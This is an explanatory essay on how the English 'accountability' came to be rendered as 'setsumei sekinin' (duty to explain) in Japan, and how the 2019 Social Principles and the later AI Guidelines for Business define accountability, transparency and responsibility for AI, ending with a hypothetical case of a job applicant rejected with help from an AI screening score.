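# Accountability as a duty to explain (setsumei sekinin) in Japan's AI guidelines

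## How accountability became a duty to explain in Japanese government and business

*Setsumei sekinin* (説明責任), the usual Japanese translation of "accountability", literally means "responsibility to explain". Writers often use *akauntabiriti* (アカウンタビリティ), a phonetic borrowing of the English word, when *setsumei sekinin* seems too narrow. The Japanese government has listed accountability among its principles for artificial intelligence since 2019, and what a company must do to satisfy that principle depends partly on how broadly one interprets the word.

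The borrowed word *akauntabiriti* and *setsumei sekinin* overlap in meaning but do not mean exactly the same thing. Nakadai (中臺, 2015), in *山本清『アカウンタビリティを考える』*, a review of a book on accountability by the public-management scholar Kiyoshi Yamamoto, looked up both words in the *Kōjien*, a standard Japanese dictionary. The 2008 edition gives the borrowed word two senses. The first is the responsibility of someone who manages property to account for it to the person who entrusted it. The second is the responsibility of companies and public bodies to explain their activities to those with an interest in them. The entry for *setsumei sekinin* only refers readers to the second, more general sense. Nakadai had always thought the two words were synonyms, and supposed that most people knew only the general meaning.

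Other languages besides Japanese lack an exact equivalent of "accountability". Hasuo (蓮生, 2010), in *アカウンタビリティーの意味* ("The meaning of accountability"), cites political scientists who hold that Italian, Spanish and French writers also have to borrow the English term, though others think the French *responsabilité* comes close. In Japan, however, the native compound *setsumei sekinin* ("duty to explain"), which has a narrower literal meaning, largely replaced the loanword within about ten years.

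### Accountability and its neighbours

A widely used definition of accountability comes from the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens and two colleagues. Kutsuma (久津摩) quotes the English text and analyses it in *accountability の意味と意義について（2）* ("On the meaning and significance of accountability"). The definition describes a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge the answers. The actor then "may face consequences". The definition requires only that consequences be possible, and they can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The political scientist Andreas Schedler had earlier proposed a harsher wording, in which the actor must be punished for misconduct.

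Kutsuma, a law professor at Fukuoka University, objects to both definitions because each describes how others control an official but omits the task the official accepted. An official who reads accountability that way may conclude that the job is to please the forum or escape punishment rather than to serve the public as a whole. Kutsuma therefore defines accountability as the responsibility that comes with being entrusted with a task, together with a duty to explain how the task was carried out so that those who entrusted it can check. Kutsuma treats sanctions as a separate matter. All of these definitions include explaining, but they differ on what else accountability involves.

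Hasuo approaches the same problem through the philosophy of law and separates two layers of accountability. First, someone who has received delegated authority owes an account of how they used it. Second, if the person who delegated the authority disapproves of the account, liability follows, which can mean blame, dismissal or a legal penalty. Hasuo takes this division from Fidelma White and Kathryn Hollingsworth, two scholars of British public audit. The division presupposes some discretion, because a subordinate whose superior approved every decision in advance has nothing left to account for afterwards.

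Accountability differs from transparency, explainability and legal liability. Suppose a city uses a computer program to rank families applying for nursery places. Transparency means disclosing information to anyone who wants it, for example by publishing the ranking rules. Explainability is the degree to which an official can tell one family why the program ranked it fortieth. Accountability means that the mayor has to defend the ranking before the city assembly, whose members can question the mayor, reject the defence and press for a remedy. Legal liability means that a court may order the city to compensate a family, whether or not anyone has explained anything.

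*Setsumei sekinin* is most easily confused with *setsumei gimu* (説明義務), a specific legal duty to explain, such as a doctor's duty to tell a patient about the risks of an operation or a seller's duty to inform a buyer. A breach of *setsumei gimu* can lead to damages, but *setsumei sekinin* carries no such remedy. Kutsuma understands the government's general duty to explain as basically not a legal responsibility, except where a statute makes it one. An official who fails to give an explanation when one is due faces public criticism and political trouble.

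### From the keeper of accounts to society at large

Before the 1990s, "accountability" was a term used mostly by accountants, who translated it as *kaikei sekinin* (会計責任), "accounting responsibility". A typical example is Matsuo's (松尾, 1989) paper on company disclosure, *会計責任の諸相とディスクロージャー*, whose English title uses "accountability" for *kaikei sekinin*. The term meant a steward's duty to look after other people's money, use it properly and report the result to those who supplied it. Tanaka's (田中, 2004) paper on how local governments make ordinances, *政策法務における住民参加とアカウンタビリティ*, finds a similar duty in Article 645 of Japan's Civil Code, which obliges an agent to report to the principal on the state and outcome of the business. Tanaka sees no reason why the same principle should not hold between residents and their local government.

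Yamamoto, in Nakadai's summary, traces accountability back to ancient Athens, where citizens who had held office or served in war reported on what they had done and needed approval for it, under threat of severe punishment. The accounting sense kept that structure, since the steward reported to a known person about a known object, the money, and had something to lose.

A much wider sense reached the general public through a book by the Dutch journalist Karel van Wolferen, published in Japanese in 1994 under a title that means roughly "The system called Japan, which does not make people happy". Van Wolferen defined accountability for Japanese readers as the duty to explain one's own judgements and actions to society. He complained that Japan's "administrators", above all its bureaucrats, did not fulfil this duty and were not trained to. Fujitani (藤谷), in *市民社会におけるアカウンタビリティとその課題* ("Accountability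 in civil society and its future challenges"), dates the wide use of the loanword from this book. Fujitani does not measure the word's use, and other factors also helped to spread it, but the date fits the other evidence.

Van Wolferen's definition includes three of Bovens's parts of accountability: an actor, an explanation and a very large forum. It doesn't mention questions, judgement or consequences, although van Wolferen plainly wanted officials to feel some pressure. It also omits money, which Fujitani brings back by comparing taxpayers to shareholders and the administration to the managers who run a company with shareholders' capital. Fujitani considers the administration's duty heavier than the managers' because shareholders can sell their shares, while taxpayers must pay and cannot choose which government to pay.

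Some citizens were already making officials explain their spending and face consequences for it. In the early 1980s, lawyers and tax accountants in Osaka, angered by the Lockheed bribery scandal, began checking how local governments spent public money, and similar "citizen ombudsman" groups later formed in other cities. In 1995 these groups used local disclosure ordinances to file simultaneous requests with prefectures across the country for records of official spending on food and drink. Fujitani reports that this spending fell by about 57.8% on average in the following year's budgets. Fujitani's interviews and historical account suggest that anger over particular scandals drove such demands far more than democratic theory did.

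In a 2013 book, Yamamoto examined why accountability became *setsumei sekinin* by tracking how often the competing terms occurred, mainly in the records of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The English loanword for accountability was first used mainly in accounting, in a sense close to its origin, *kaikei sekinin* (accounting responsibility). As the responsibilities under discussion spread beyond finance, speakers moved away from it, and in the late 1990s usage converged on *setsumei sekinin*. Nakadai's review describes the direction of this change but gives no counts.

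Yamamoto gives two main reasons. People did not accurately understand the English word when it arrived, and they wanted a concept without the technical associations of accounting. The first is hard to establish from word frequencies, which are evidence of when usage shifted, not of what speakers understood. The second is easier to believe, because a minister answering for a failed policy would have sounded odd promising "accounting responsibility". Yamamoto argues that the meaning changed along with the word, from a responsibility to report afterwards, backed by punishment, to a responsibility to explain results and persuade those concerned. Yamamoto objects to the translation for this reason.

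### The disclosure law and the choice of *sekimu*

The government prepared a national freedom of information law during the same years that Diet usage converged. Municipalities had acted earlier, and the town of Kaneyama in Yamagata prefecture brought Japan's first disclosure ordinance into force in April 1982. According to *情報公開法の制定・施行に係る主な経緯*, an official chronology from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), the national government established an Administrative Reform Committee in December 1994. The committee's subcommittee on disclosure met 57 times before November 1996, and the cabinet sent a bill to the Diet in March 1998. The law passed in 1999 and took effect in April 2001.

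The Administrative Reform Committee's (行政改革委員会) *情報公開法制の確立に関する意見* (1996) described the aim of disclosure in terms close to accountability in the full sense. Government was to show the people its activities as they were, so that each citizen could examine and evaluate them. Article 1 of the information disclosure law states that disclosure is to ensure that the government fulfils its duty to explain its activities to the people, and to promote fair and democratic administration that is subject to the people's accurate understanding and criticism.

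Many constitutional scholars wanted the law to rest instead on the people's "right to know", which they derived from the constitution's guarantee of free expression. Others doubted that this right was definite enough for a court to enforce, and the drafters left it out. Later case law was also cautious. In a 2001 judgment that the ministry (総務省) quotes in a survey of rulings, the Kyoto District Court accepted that the constitution protects a right to know, but held that it remains abstract until a statute sets standards for disclosure and grants a concrete claim. Even so, Matsumura (松村, 2015) notes in *住民自治の充実に向けた情報公開制度の方向性*, a paper on local disclosure, that explanations of the system still commonly appeal either to the right to know or to accountability.

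Article 1 uses the noun *sekimu* (責務), a duty that goes with a position, rather than *sekinin* (責任), the everyday word for responsibility, which also covers legal liability. Kutsuma says in a footnote that the article uses *sekimu* because the government's duty to explain is not basically a legal responsibility. Kutsuma cites no drafting record for this reading, but it agrees with how the law works. Citizens can enforce their right to request documents, but they cannot sue under Article 1 for a poor explanation. Kutsuma also remarks that handing over a document is, strictly speaking, not an explanation. The choice of noun fits Hasuo's scheme, in which *sekimu* is the term for the first layer, the obligation that comes with a role, as opposed to the liability that follows when the account fails.

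Kutsuma also compares Article 1 with foreign models. New Zealand's 1982 disclosure law includes accountability among its purposes, and a 1994 American government guide took the idea from a 1978 court ruling. Kutsuma argues that in those texts accountability meant the whole responsibility that officials hold on the people's behalf, which included explanation. Article 1 includes only the duty to explain. If Kutsuma is right, the meaning narrowed in the statute as well as in ordinary speech.

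Later writers tended to drop the distinction between *sekimu* and *sekinin*. Fujitani, for example, writes that Article 1 expressly provides for the government's *setsumei sekinin*. Tanaka observes that after the article was enacted, administrative law textbooks began to list a "principle of accountability" among the basic principles of public administration, but were generally vague about what it legally requires. Local government, Tanaka's own field, needed something more practical, so Tanaka proposes a list of what a mayor should publish with a draft ordinance, including the reasons for it, the alternatives considered, the expected cost and the response to public comments. Tanaka also reports that specialists in public administration already had a stricter notion of accountability. For them it means answering a principal who finds one's performance inadequate, and it requires resolving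 the dissatisfaction as well as describing the work.

Language planners then confirmed the new usage. Hasuo records that in December 2000 the National Language Council, a government advisory body, issued guidance to replace the loanword with *setsumei sekinin*. In October 2004 the national language institute took up the word in its *第3回「外来語」言い換え提案* (国立国語研究所, 2004), the third in a series of proposals for replacing loanwords that official papers and newspapers used but ordinary readers did not understand. Few people knew the loanword. In survey data printed in the institute's *「外来語」言い換え提案で取り上げた外来語* (国立国語研究所), 12.0% of respondents recognised *akauntabiritī* (the spelling with a long final vowel), 4.4% understood it and 2.1% used it. The word was heavily concentrated in government white papers. Its use in newspapers began and grew quickly in the late 1990s, then fell in the 2000s as the use of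 *setsumei sekinin* grew.

The institute recommended *setsumei sekinin* but cautioned that readers might take it to mean a responsibility to give an explanation, whereas the loanword meant a responsibility to keep oneself able to explain, with information ready for disclosure at any time. A company can hold a press conference after an accident, for example, without having kept any of the records others would need to check its statements. But *setsumei sekinin* was already taking hold, and the institute judged that a third term would cause confusion, so it advised writers to keep the translation and add a gloss where precision mattered.

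### Companies and their widening audience

In business, accountability had a firmer starting point because company managers already owed investors a financial report. Kokubu (國部, 2015), in *アカウンタビリティ革命* ("The accountability revolution"), describes how accounting scholars extended that duty because law could not regulate every social and environmental effect of a business in detail. Kokubu gives the example of carbon dioxide emissions, for which a legislature can hardly set a separate limit for each company. If companies were to act voluntarily, something other than law had to oblige them to report, and scholars looked to accountability for that obligation.

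It was hard to say who had entrusted a company with what. The British accounting scholar Rob Gray and colleagues proposed a social contract, under which a company owes society a report on its social responsibilities even where no law requires one. In Japan, Hiroshi Yoshida had argued in 1978 that citizens, consumers and workers hold a kind of social stake in a company, which creates a duty to report just as a financial stake does. Atsuo Mukaiyama went further in 2003 and suggested that being affected by a company might be enough to give people a moral claim to information, even if they had entrusted it with nothing.

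Kokubu also reports the main objection, which Shinji Horiguchi raised in 2009. No body speaks for everyone a company affects, and those people have never been given authority over it, so the concept cannot settle what the company owes them. Shareholders can vote directors out at a meeting, but society has no equivalent forum. As the audience widens, a smaller share of the people who can expect an explanation can act on it. Ishihara (2017) notes in *A study of accountability* that the burden on companies nonetheless grows as a wider range of stakeholders gains the right to request information.

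Rules for listed companies have continued to focus on shareholders. The 2021 version of the Tokyo Stock Exchange's Corporate Governance Code, which companies must either follow or give reasons for not following, bases the board's work on two responsibilities to shareholders: *jutakusha sekinin*, the responsibility of a trustee, and *setsumei sekinin*. The English version has "fiduciary responsibility and accountability". The Japanese has a separate term for the task entrusted to the board, so *setsumei sekinin* refers only to answering for that task. In English, "accountability" could plausibly cover both.

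By 2008, *setsumei sekinin* had also spread into science and technology policy, the field that later produced Japan's AI principles. Shimabayashi, Hayashizaki and Torii (2008) found the term in policy papers, official documents and media coverage of research, but judged that the concept behind it was still unclear.

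## Accountability as explanation: the 2019 Social Principles

In research policy, accountability meant explaining oneself to outsiders well before AI became a concern. A 1999 project summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, describes accountability in academic work as an obligation to provide information and account for one's conduct. The project's members reasoned that researchers use society's resources and must show what they do with them. *Search for Phases of Responsibility for Explanation on Science and Technology* (Shimabayashi, Hayashizaki and Torii, 2008) treats *setsumei sekinin* as a social responsibility of scientists and engineers. It identifies four phases in which they must explain themselves to society, and finds that the phases in government policy do not match. The 2019 Social Principles also made explanation central, this time for AI.

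### Why explanation might come first

People who entrust a task to someone else can rarely watch it being done. Voters don't sit in on a ministry's meetings, and shareholders don't see most of what managers decide. They need an account of the work to check it, and they have to check it before they can fairly reward or punish anyone.

Kutsuma, whose definition pairs an entrusted task with a duty to explain it, develops this argument for public officials. The task is the main responsibility (*hontaiteki sekinin*), which for an official means governing for the people as a whole. Explaining it, with figures and other evidence, is the attached responsibility (*futaiteki sekinin*). Officials can't explain everything they do. How much they must explain depends on how important the matter is, whether it requires secrecy, and whether parliament or the public has asked.

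Kutsuma leaves sanctions out of this definition but does not want to abolish them. Sanctions apply to too few decisions. Voters choose a person rather than a policy on each subject, and the news media mostly follow stories that attract an audience. Expert committees examine decisions more closely, but they work out of public view and can turn into a cosy "village" of people with shared interests.

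The prospect of being checked affects far more of an official's work. Kutsuma argues that people fear that their careless work will come to light and that others will judge their worth by it. An official who may have to explain a decision will therefore prepare it more carefully, even if no penalty would follow. Laws on record-keeping and disclosure strengthen this effect because they let people examine a decision years later. The prospect of being checked also helps officials when no law tells them what to do, since they can look for the option they could best defend in public. Bovens likewise holds that officials adjust their decisions in advance when they expect to have to explain them.

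This is plausible, but Kutsuma supports it with reasoning and administrative experience, not measurements. The effect also depends on whether anyone can check, because officials who expect nobody to understand their records have little reason to worry about what those records show. Kutsuma concedes that officials who face no controls or sanctions may gather arguments for the status quo and their own positions, and that people can use words to cover up a failure.

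Kutsuma also finds *setsumei sekinin* too narrow a translation of "accountability" because it leaves out the main responsibility. This analysis therefore supports treating explanation as a central part of accountability, but not all of it. It also concerns government, where citizens have entrusted officials with a task, whereas a company's AI system can affect people who never entrusted the company with anything.

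### What the sixth principle requires

Work on a single set of AI principles for the whole government began in May 2018, according to the communications ministry (総務省). An expert council drafted them. Its chair was Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo, and its members came from companies, universities, law and medicine. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議) final text, *人間中心の AI 社会原則* (2019), contains seven principles, and the sixth covers fairness, *setsumei sekinin* and transparency.

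The sixth principle calls for fair and transparent decision-making, a duty to explain the results of decisions, and trust in the technology. The loanword *akauntabiriti* follows *setsumei sekinin* in brackets. The purpose is to prevent the use of AI from exposing people to unjust discrimination or to treatment that offends human dignity. To that end, people must be able to obtain an explanation of matters such as:

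- the fact that AI is in use;
- the methods of obtaining and using the data;
- the arrangements for ensuring that the AI's results are appropriate.

The explanation must suit the use and the circumstances. In the earlier example of the city that ranks families for nursery places by computer, parents could expect to learn that a program produces the ranking, which records it uses and how the city checks the results. If the city used AI only to sort its incoming mail, it would owe residents much less explanation.

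The principle also calls for open dialogue, where necessary, about the use, adoption and operation of AI, so that people can understand and judge an AI system's proposals. This dialogue is the closest the principle comes to Bovens's forum, the body that can question an actor and judge the answers. Parents at a public meeting could question the nursery ranking and object to it. But the principle does not specify who must attend such a meeting or give participants any power over the outcome.

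### A model's reasoning or its safeguards

The three listed items do not include an AI system's reasoning for a particular output, so a city could cover all of them without telling a family why the program ranked it fortieth. Earlier drafts came closer to requiring such an explanation.

The minutes of the Review Council's (人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議) seventh meeting, on 6 November 2018, describe a draft that called for *setsumei sekinin* for the process of decision-making rather than its results, and for an explanation of how the AI system operates. The requirement to explain the system's operation was still in the draft that officials summarised in the minutes of the eighth meeting, on 13 December, but it was no longer in the draft principles, *人間中心の AI 社会原則（案）*, when the council invited public comment on them.

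| Version | What people must be able to have explained | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 6 November 2018 | The AI system's operation, including methods of obtaining and using data | As far as possible |
| Draft of 13 December 2018 | The system's operation, including methods of obtaining data and of using AI | Appropriate to the context |
| Draft for public comment | The fact that AI is in use, methods of obtaining and using data, and arrangements for ensuring appropriate results | Appropriate to the circumstances |
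| Final text, 29 March 2019 | The same as in the draft for public comment | Appropriate to the use and the circumstances |

At the November meeting, several members had wanted more on this subject. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN warned that companies found AI hard to adopt because nobody could tell what it was doing. Nakagawa asked the council to consider what information would let an ordinary person judge an AI system's proposals. Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, questioned the phrase "as far as possible" and suggested a duty to keep and provide the materials needed to understand how a system operates. Ohya listed keeping and providing separately because a company might have too many logs to publish, or trade secrets in them, but could still hand them over to investigators.

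The final version of the sixth principle includes no such duty to keep records. It also omits a distinction that a representative of the electronics company NEC described at the same meeting. The representative reported that standards bodies were settling on "explainability" for an account that a lay person can follow, and on "transparency" for what a specialist can work out from the logs. The principle has "transparency" in its title, but its list does not require anyone to disclose their logs.

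The Social Principles therefore require people to be told about the use of AI and the safeguards around it, but they contain no general requirement to explain a model's reasoning. A stronger duty could still arise in particular cases, because the list is open-ended and the explanation has to suit the use. When a bank refuses someone a loan, a description of its testing procedures may not be an appropriate explanation, and the applicant could reasonably ask for the main reasons. The dialogue's aim of helping people understand an AI system's proposals supports this reading. But this is an interpretation, and a company that disagreed could point to the wording of the list.

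### Responsibility for consequences

The first of the seven principles, the human-centric principle, covers responsibility for what AI does. Those involved in developing, providing and using AI should share responsibility for the consequences appropriately, depending on the nature of the problem. The Japanese word here is *sekinin*, without *setsumei*. If the nursery program wrongly rejected a family, this principle would apply to how the city and its software supplier divide responsibility for the harm, and the sixth to what they tell the parents.

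Ohya had described this difference to the drafters as two ways of being accountable. One is to explain how a system works and let the other person decide whether to rely on it. The other is to withhold the details but promise to answer for the results if something goes wrong, much as patients trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. Ohya wanted the text to treat the two separately. Nakagawa asked for wording showing how closely explanation and responsibility are connected, because it is hard to assign blame for a decision that nobody can explain. The final text separates the two without connecting them. A good explanation does not cancel anyone's responsibility, but neither principle settles how a poor explanation should affect a party's share of it.

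The drafters also struggled to decide which human decision should carry responsibility. Under the November draft, people would judge the AI's proposals. Hiroaki Kitano, the vice-chair, objected that a self-driving car would be dangerous if a person had to approve every turn. Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan Nipponkoa said that his company's staff had at first checked every AI decision before a contract went out. On simple contracts the system became more accurate than they were, so they now checked the algorithm instead of each transaction. Ohya proposed basing responsibility on the decision to use a system or to offer it to the public. The final wording fits that proposal, since under it people decide how to use AI but are not required to review each output.

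The word "appropriately" leaves open much of how responsibility should be shared, and at least one drafter preferred this. Susumu Hirano, a specialist in tort law at Chuo University, advised the council not to settle liability in detail because countries had not yet worked out the answers. Compulsory insurance, for example, might compensate victims quickly, but Hirano objected to making a car manufacturer liable for an accident that was not its fault.

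### Whom the principles address

The Social Principles address society as a whole, particularly the state's legislative and administrative bodies. This helps explain why the sixth principle does not say who must give the explanations it requires. A legislature could act on it by passing a disclosure rule, and a ministry by issuing guidance, but the principle does not list duties for companies.

The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council left the details for developers and businesses to separate "AI development and utilisation principles". Companies were to write these themselves, based on the Social Principles, and the council hoped that countries would agree on a shared framework that was neither regulatory nor binding. Hirano had pointed out in November that another expert group had already spent a year or two on similar rules, and Kitano agreed that it made no sense to repeat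 the work.

On 27 November 2018 the business newspaper *Nikkei* ran a front-page story on the draft principles. It described a demand for *setsumei sekinin* from companies as the draft's main element and mentioned legislation. Worried enquiries followed, and Sudoh opened the December meeting by saying that neither the government nor the council's chairs had any such plan. When a member later asked whether anyone could be punished for breaking the principles, Sudoh answered that they were non-binding ideals and that the hope was for guidelines to reflect them.

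### Reading "accountability" in English

The official translation, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, has "appropriate accountability for the results" where the Japanese has *setsumei sekinin* followed by *akauntabiriti* in brackets. English readers can't see that the first term literally means a duty to explain, or that the drafters added a second. The drafters may have added it only to identify the English term that *setsumei sekinin* usually translates, or to indicate that they meant more than explaining. Ohya's comments show that at least one drafter had the wider sense in mind, but every item on the principle's list concerns disclosure.

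In the Japanese text, the idea that particular companies must answer for systems that malfunction belongs mainly to the human-centric principle. English readers are likely to expect it in the sixth Social Principle because of texts such as the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*. Under that principle, the organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI are accountable for its proper functioning and should keep data, processes and decisions traceable.

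The Japanese and English versions also differ on who is protected and who is responsible. Under the Japanese version, people must be able to obtain explanations, whereas the English version states only that explanations "should be given". The Japanese version is meant to protect everyone from discrimination through the use of AI, but the English version refers to "people who use AI", which would leave out a job applicant whom an employer's software had rejected. In the human-centric principle, the English version makes "the appropriate stakeholders" responsible for the consequences and omits the Japanese word for sharing (*buntan*). A developer could take this to mean that responsibility falls on some other, more appropriate party, whereas under the Japanese version those who develop, provide and use AI are supposed to divide it among themselves.

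## Accountability as bearing responsibility: the AI Guidelines for Business

Yamamoto objects to the term *setsumei sekinin* because it leaves out the penalty. A company whose product has injured someone can answer every question from reporters and then truthfully announce that it has fulfilled its *setsumei sekinin*, in the literal sense of the term.

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the physician who chaired the Diet's inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, similarly complains that the usual translation reduces accountability from carrying out the responsibilities of one's position to talking about them. His view of accountability is closer to Kutsuma's "main responsibility" than to Yamamoto's penalty. *Setsumei sekinin* does not convey that someone has to make sure a person or company answers for the harm. That need remains even if, as a defender of the translation could argue, penalties are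 a matter for the law and a word for explaining need not cover them.

Although neither objection was about AI, the ministries that wrote Japan's AI guidelines for companies came to prefer the loanword *akauntabiriti* and eventually defined it in a way that addresses part of each objection.

### Which word the ministries used

In April 2016 Japan presented a first outline of AI development principles to a meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu. An expert conference under MIC, the communications ministry, developed the outline into draft guidelines for developers and published them in July 2017 as a basis for international discussion. The draft's accountability principle used the word *akauntabiriti*. Its notes were mainly about giving users information on a system's technical characteristics and listening to the views of those affected.

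The same conference (AIネットワーク社会推進会議) turned to the use of AI in its *AI利活用ガイドライン* (2019), issued on 9 August, a little over four months after the Social Principles. It intended the guidelines as a handbook for companies writing their own AI principles, a task the Social Principles had left to them. The last of the ten principles again uses *akauntabiriti*, this time with a footnote defining it. Under this definition, to gain the understanding of the people affected by a decision, a company must be able to identify who is responsible, explain the reasons for the decision and, where necessary, pay damages or other compensation.

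This definition covers both explaining and making amends, but the practical advice under the principle is almost all about explaining. In the conference's detailed annex, providers and business users fulfil their accountability by describing the system's characteristics, talking with stakeholders, and publishing a policy on their use of AI that includes its scope, its risks and a contact point. Compensation, insurance to help pay for it, and independent investigation of serious accidents appear under the safety and security principles instead.

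The governance guidelines from METI, the industry ministry, which reached version 1.1 in 2022, covered how a company should organise itself to put AI principles into practice. They later became the basis for the governance advice in the AI Guidelines for Business. Under that advice, a company should analyse its risks, set goals, build a management system to meet them and evaluate the results. While running the system, it should provide outsiders with transparency and *akauntabiriti* about its goals and progress towards them.

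The two ministries merged and revised the 2017, 2019 and 2022 guidelines to make the AI Guidelines for Business, first issued in April 2024. The draft, *AI事業者ガイドライン案*, already contained a new definition of accountability. *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (総務省・経済産業省, 2025) repeats this definition, changing only "this document" to "these guidelines". The April 2024 edition, issued between the two, very probably contained it too.

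| Text | Japanese word | What accountability involves |
|---|---|---|
| Draft development guidelines, 2017 | *akauntabiriti* | Informing users and listening to stakeholders |
| Social Principles, March 2019 | *setsumei sekinin*, with *akauntabiriti* in brackets | Explaining the use of AI and the safeguards around it |
| Utilisation guidelines, August 2019 | *akauntabiriti* | Identifying a responsible person, giving reasons and compensating where necessary |
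| AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.1, 2025 | *akauntabiriti* in the principle, *setsumei sekinin* in one duty of business users | Bearing responsibility in fact and in law, and preparing the conditions for it |

### The footnote on accountability

The current edition has ten common guiding principles for developers, providers and business users. Transparency is principle 6 and accountability is principle 7, whereas the Social Principles had put both under one heading with fairness. In the provisional English translation, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, 2026), a footnote to the title of principle 7 defines accountability as "the concept of taking actual and legal responsibilities for AI" and of setting the prerequisites for taking them.

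The ministries reach this definition by noting that some people define accountability as explainability, and then placing the disclosure of information under transparency instead. The Japanese term they set aside is *setsumei kanōsei* (説明可能性), or explainability, and the footnote does not mention *setsumei sekinin*. The two terms are easy to confuse because both begin with *setsumei* ("explanation"). Explainability depends on the system and on what people can learn about it, but only a person or an organisation can have a duty to explain. Strictly, then, the ministries reject the idea that a company is accountable merely because its system is explainable, but they don't reject the duty to explain.

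A company's legal responsibility, such as a duty to pay damages or honour a contract, comes from existing law. The guidelines are not binding and add nothing to that liability. The ministries do not define responsibility "in fact" (*jijitsujō*, 事実上). The most natural reading is that a company should deal with the practical results of its AI even when no court would order it to, for example by correcting a wrong result or switching off a faulty system.

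Most of principle 7 covers the prerequisites. Without records or anyone in charge, a company willing to take responsibility may still be unable to work out what went wrong. Unlike the 2019 utilisation guidelines, principle 7 does not mention compensation. The ministries replaced that specific remedy with the broader idea of legal responsibility, and what an injured person can recover depends on the applicable law.

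### What belongs to transparency

The ministries use "transparency" for all disclosure of information, but acknowledge that other bodies divide the subject differently. The American standards institute NIST, for example, uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it reached that decision.

Under Principle 6, on transparency, companies should log how they trained a system, its inputs and outputs, and the grounds for its decisions, as far as the amount and content of the data reasonably allow. In deciding how long to keep the logs, they should consider whether someone may need them to find the cause of an accident or prove liability for damages. The 2023–24 draft mentioned only the purpose and frequency of logging. The addition makes the logs useful for accountability as well as transparency.

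Companies should also give stakeholders information suited to their knowledge, such as:

- the fact that AI is in use, and how widely;
- the methods of collecting and labelling data;
- the methods of training and evaluating the system;
- the system's abilities and limits, and its proper and improper uses.

None of this necessarily requires a company to disclose its algorithms or source code, and the company may protect privacy and trade secrets. In the draft, the ministries stated more firmly that they did not expect such disclosure. By version 1.1, they had added "necessarily" and a condition that the company must still meet the requirements for explainability and accountability. A company can therefore keep its code secret, but citing secrecy is not enough when someone wants an explanation.

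Explainability depends on cooperation between companies. The business that deals with the public usually knows what people want explained, while the developer knows how the model works. Business users should therefore tell providers and developers what explanations they need, and providers should do the same with developers. If they wait until someone complains, the developer may not have recorded the necessary information.

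### The six parts of accountability

Under principle 7, each company should do the following to a reasonable extent, depending on its role and on the risk its AI poses:

- keep the origin of data and the decisions made during development, provision or use traceable, both forwards and backwards;
- explain regularly to stakeholders how it is following the common guiding principles;
- name a person responsible for fulfilling its accountability;
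- settle who is responsible for what, through contracts or voluntary commitments;
- publish policies where necessary, accept reports of errors, and plan for harm to stakeholders' interests;
- document all this and keep the documents available for a set period.

Only the regular explanation is directly about explaining, and it mainly covers the company's own conduct. For example, a provider might report which risks of bias it has found and what it has done about them. Under transparency, the same provider would describe the system's training data and limits. The two principles therefore differ partly in what is explained, which is the AI itself under transparency (principle 6) and what the company has done about it under accountability (principle 7). Bovens's definition also concerns explanations of conduct. The principles still overlap considerably, because a company can hardly justify its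 safeguards without describing the system they are meant to control.

Naming a responsible person gives outsiders someone to hold to the company's commitments. The ministries do not specify how senior this person should be or what should happen if they do the job badly. When companies divide responsibility by contract, the contract can settle which of them pays for a repair, but a member of the public who has not signed it may not know it exists. The ministries say companies can also make such arrangements with people outside the businesses, but leave the terms to the parties.

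The ministries address such people in a footnote on harm to stakeholders' interests. If someone who has been disadvantaged by an AI evaluation asks for information, the company should preferably respond appropriately, within the necessary scope. If a court orders disclosure, the company must comply. The draft had no such footnote.

### Explaining to the person under evaluation

Each kind of business has additional duties to pass information towards the public. Developers explain to providers that a model's performance may change after people start using it, and what they have done about bias. They also document their data, labelling and algorithms, as far as possible in a form that third parties can check, although they need not publish every document. Providers warn business users about unsuitable data and about entering personal information carelessly, and draw up terms of service.

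Business users have the fullest duty to explain. Under version 1.1, a business that wants to use an AI system's output as a reference when evaluating a person should tell that person it is using AI. It should follow the recommended procedures for accuracy, fairness and transparency, and a human should make a reasonable judgement. If the person asks, the business should fulfil its *setsumei sekinin*.

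The Japanese text uses a different word for this duty than for the principle it comes under, which is called *akauntabiriti*. The different word fits, because the person has asked for an explanation and the business is to give one. The English translation of version 1.2 uses "accountability" for both, which hides the change of word in the Japanese of version 1.1. An English reader could easily miss that the older, narrower idea remains part of the newer one.

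This duty goes further than the MIC conference's 2019 advice. The conference considered it desirable for a business to publish its AI policy, but did not necessarily expect this if the AI was only a tool for human analysis or if a person genuinely made the final decision. Under the later guidelines, a business should notify the person affected even if the AI's output is only a reference. That covers much of the AI used in hiring, since employers commonly leave the final choice to a recruiter.

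### An invented example: a rejected job applicant

Hiring appears several times in the appendix to version 1.2 (総務省, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）*, 2026). In one sample case, a corporate group's own staff build an AI system from past application forms and hiring results to help recruiters with new applications. In another passage, an IT company builds a hiring system that discriminates against women because most of the applicants in ten years of training data were men. The company tries to correct the system but abandons it for fear that it would discriminate in other ways. The appendix also describes a recruitment service that predicted which job seekers would withdraw or decline an offer, without clearly telling them so. The service closed after criticism of how it had handled their data.

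In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker buys a screening service from a personnel software company, which built the service on another firm's AI model. The service gives each written application a score out of 100. A recruiter sees a score of 38, rejects the applicant and sends a standard letter. The applicant writes back to ask why.

The furniture maker, as the business user, should have told applicants beforehand that it would use AI to help evaluate them. The recruiter should also have made a real judgement instead of copying the score. The ministries warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated result too much, and suggest that people think of their own reasons before approving a result. A recruiter who had done this could tell the applicant, for instance, that the job required experience with export documents and the application showed none, instead of having only the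 score of 38 to cite.

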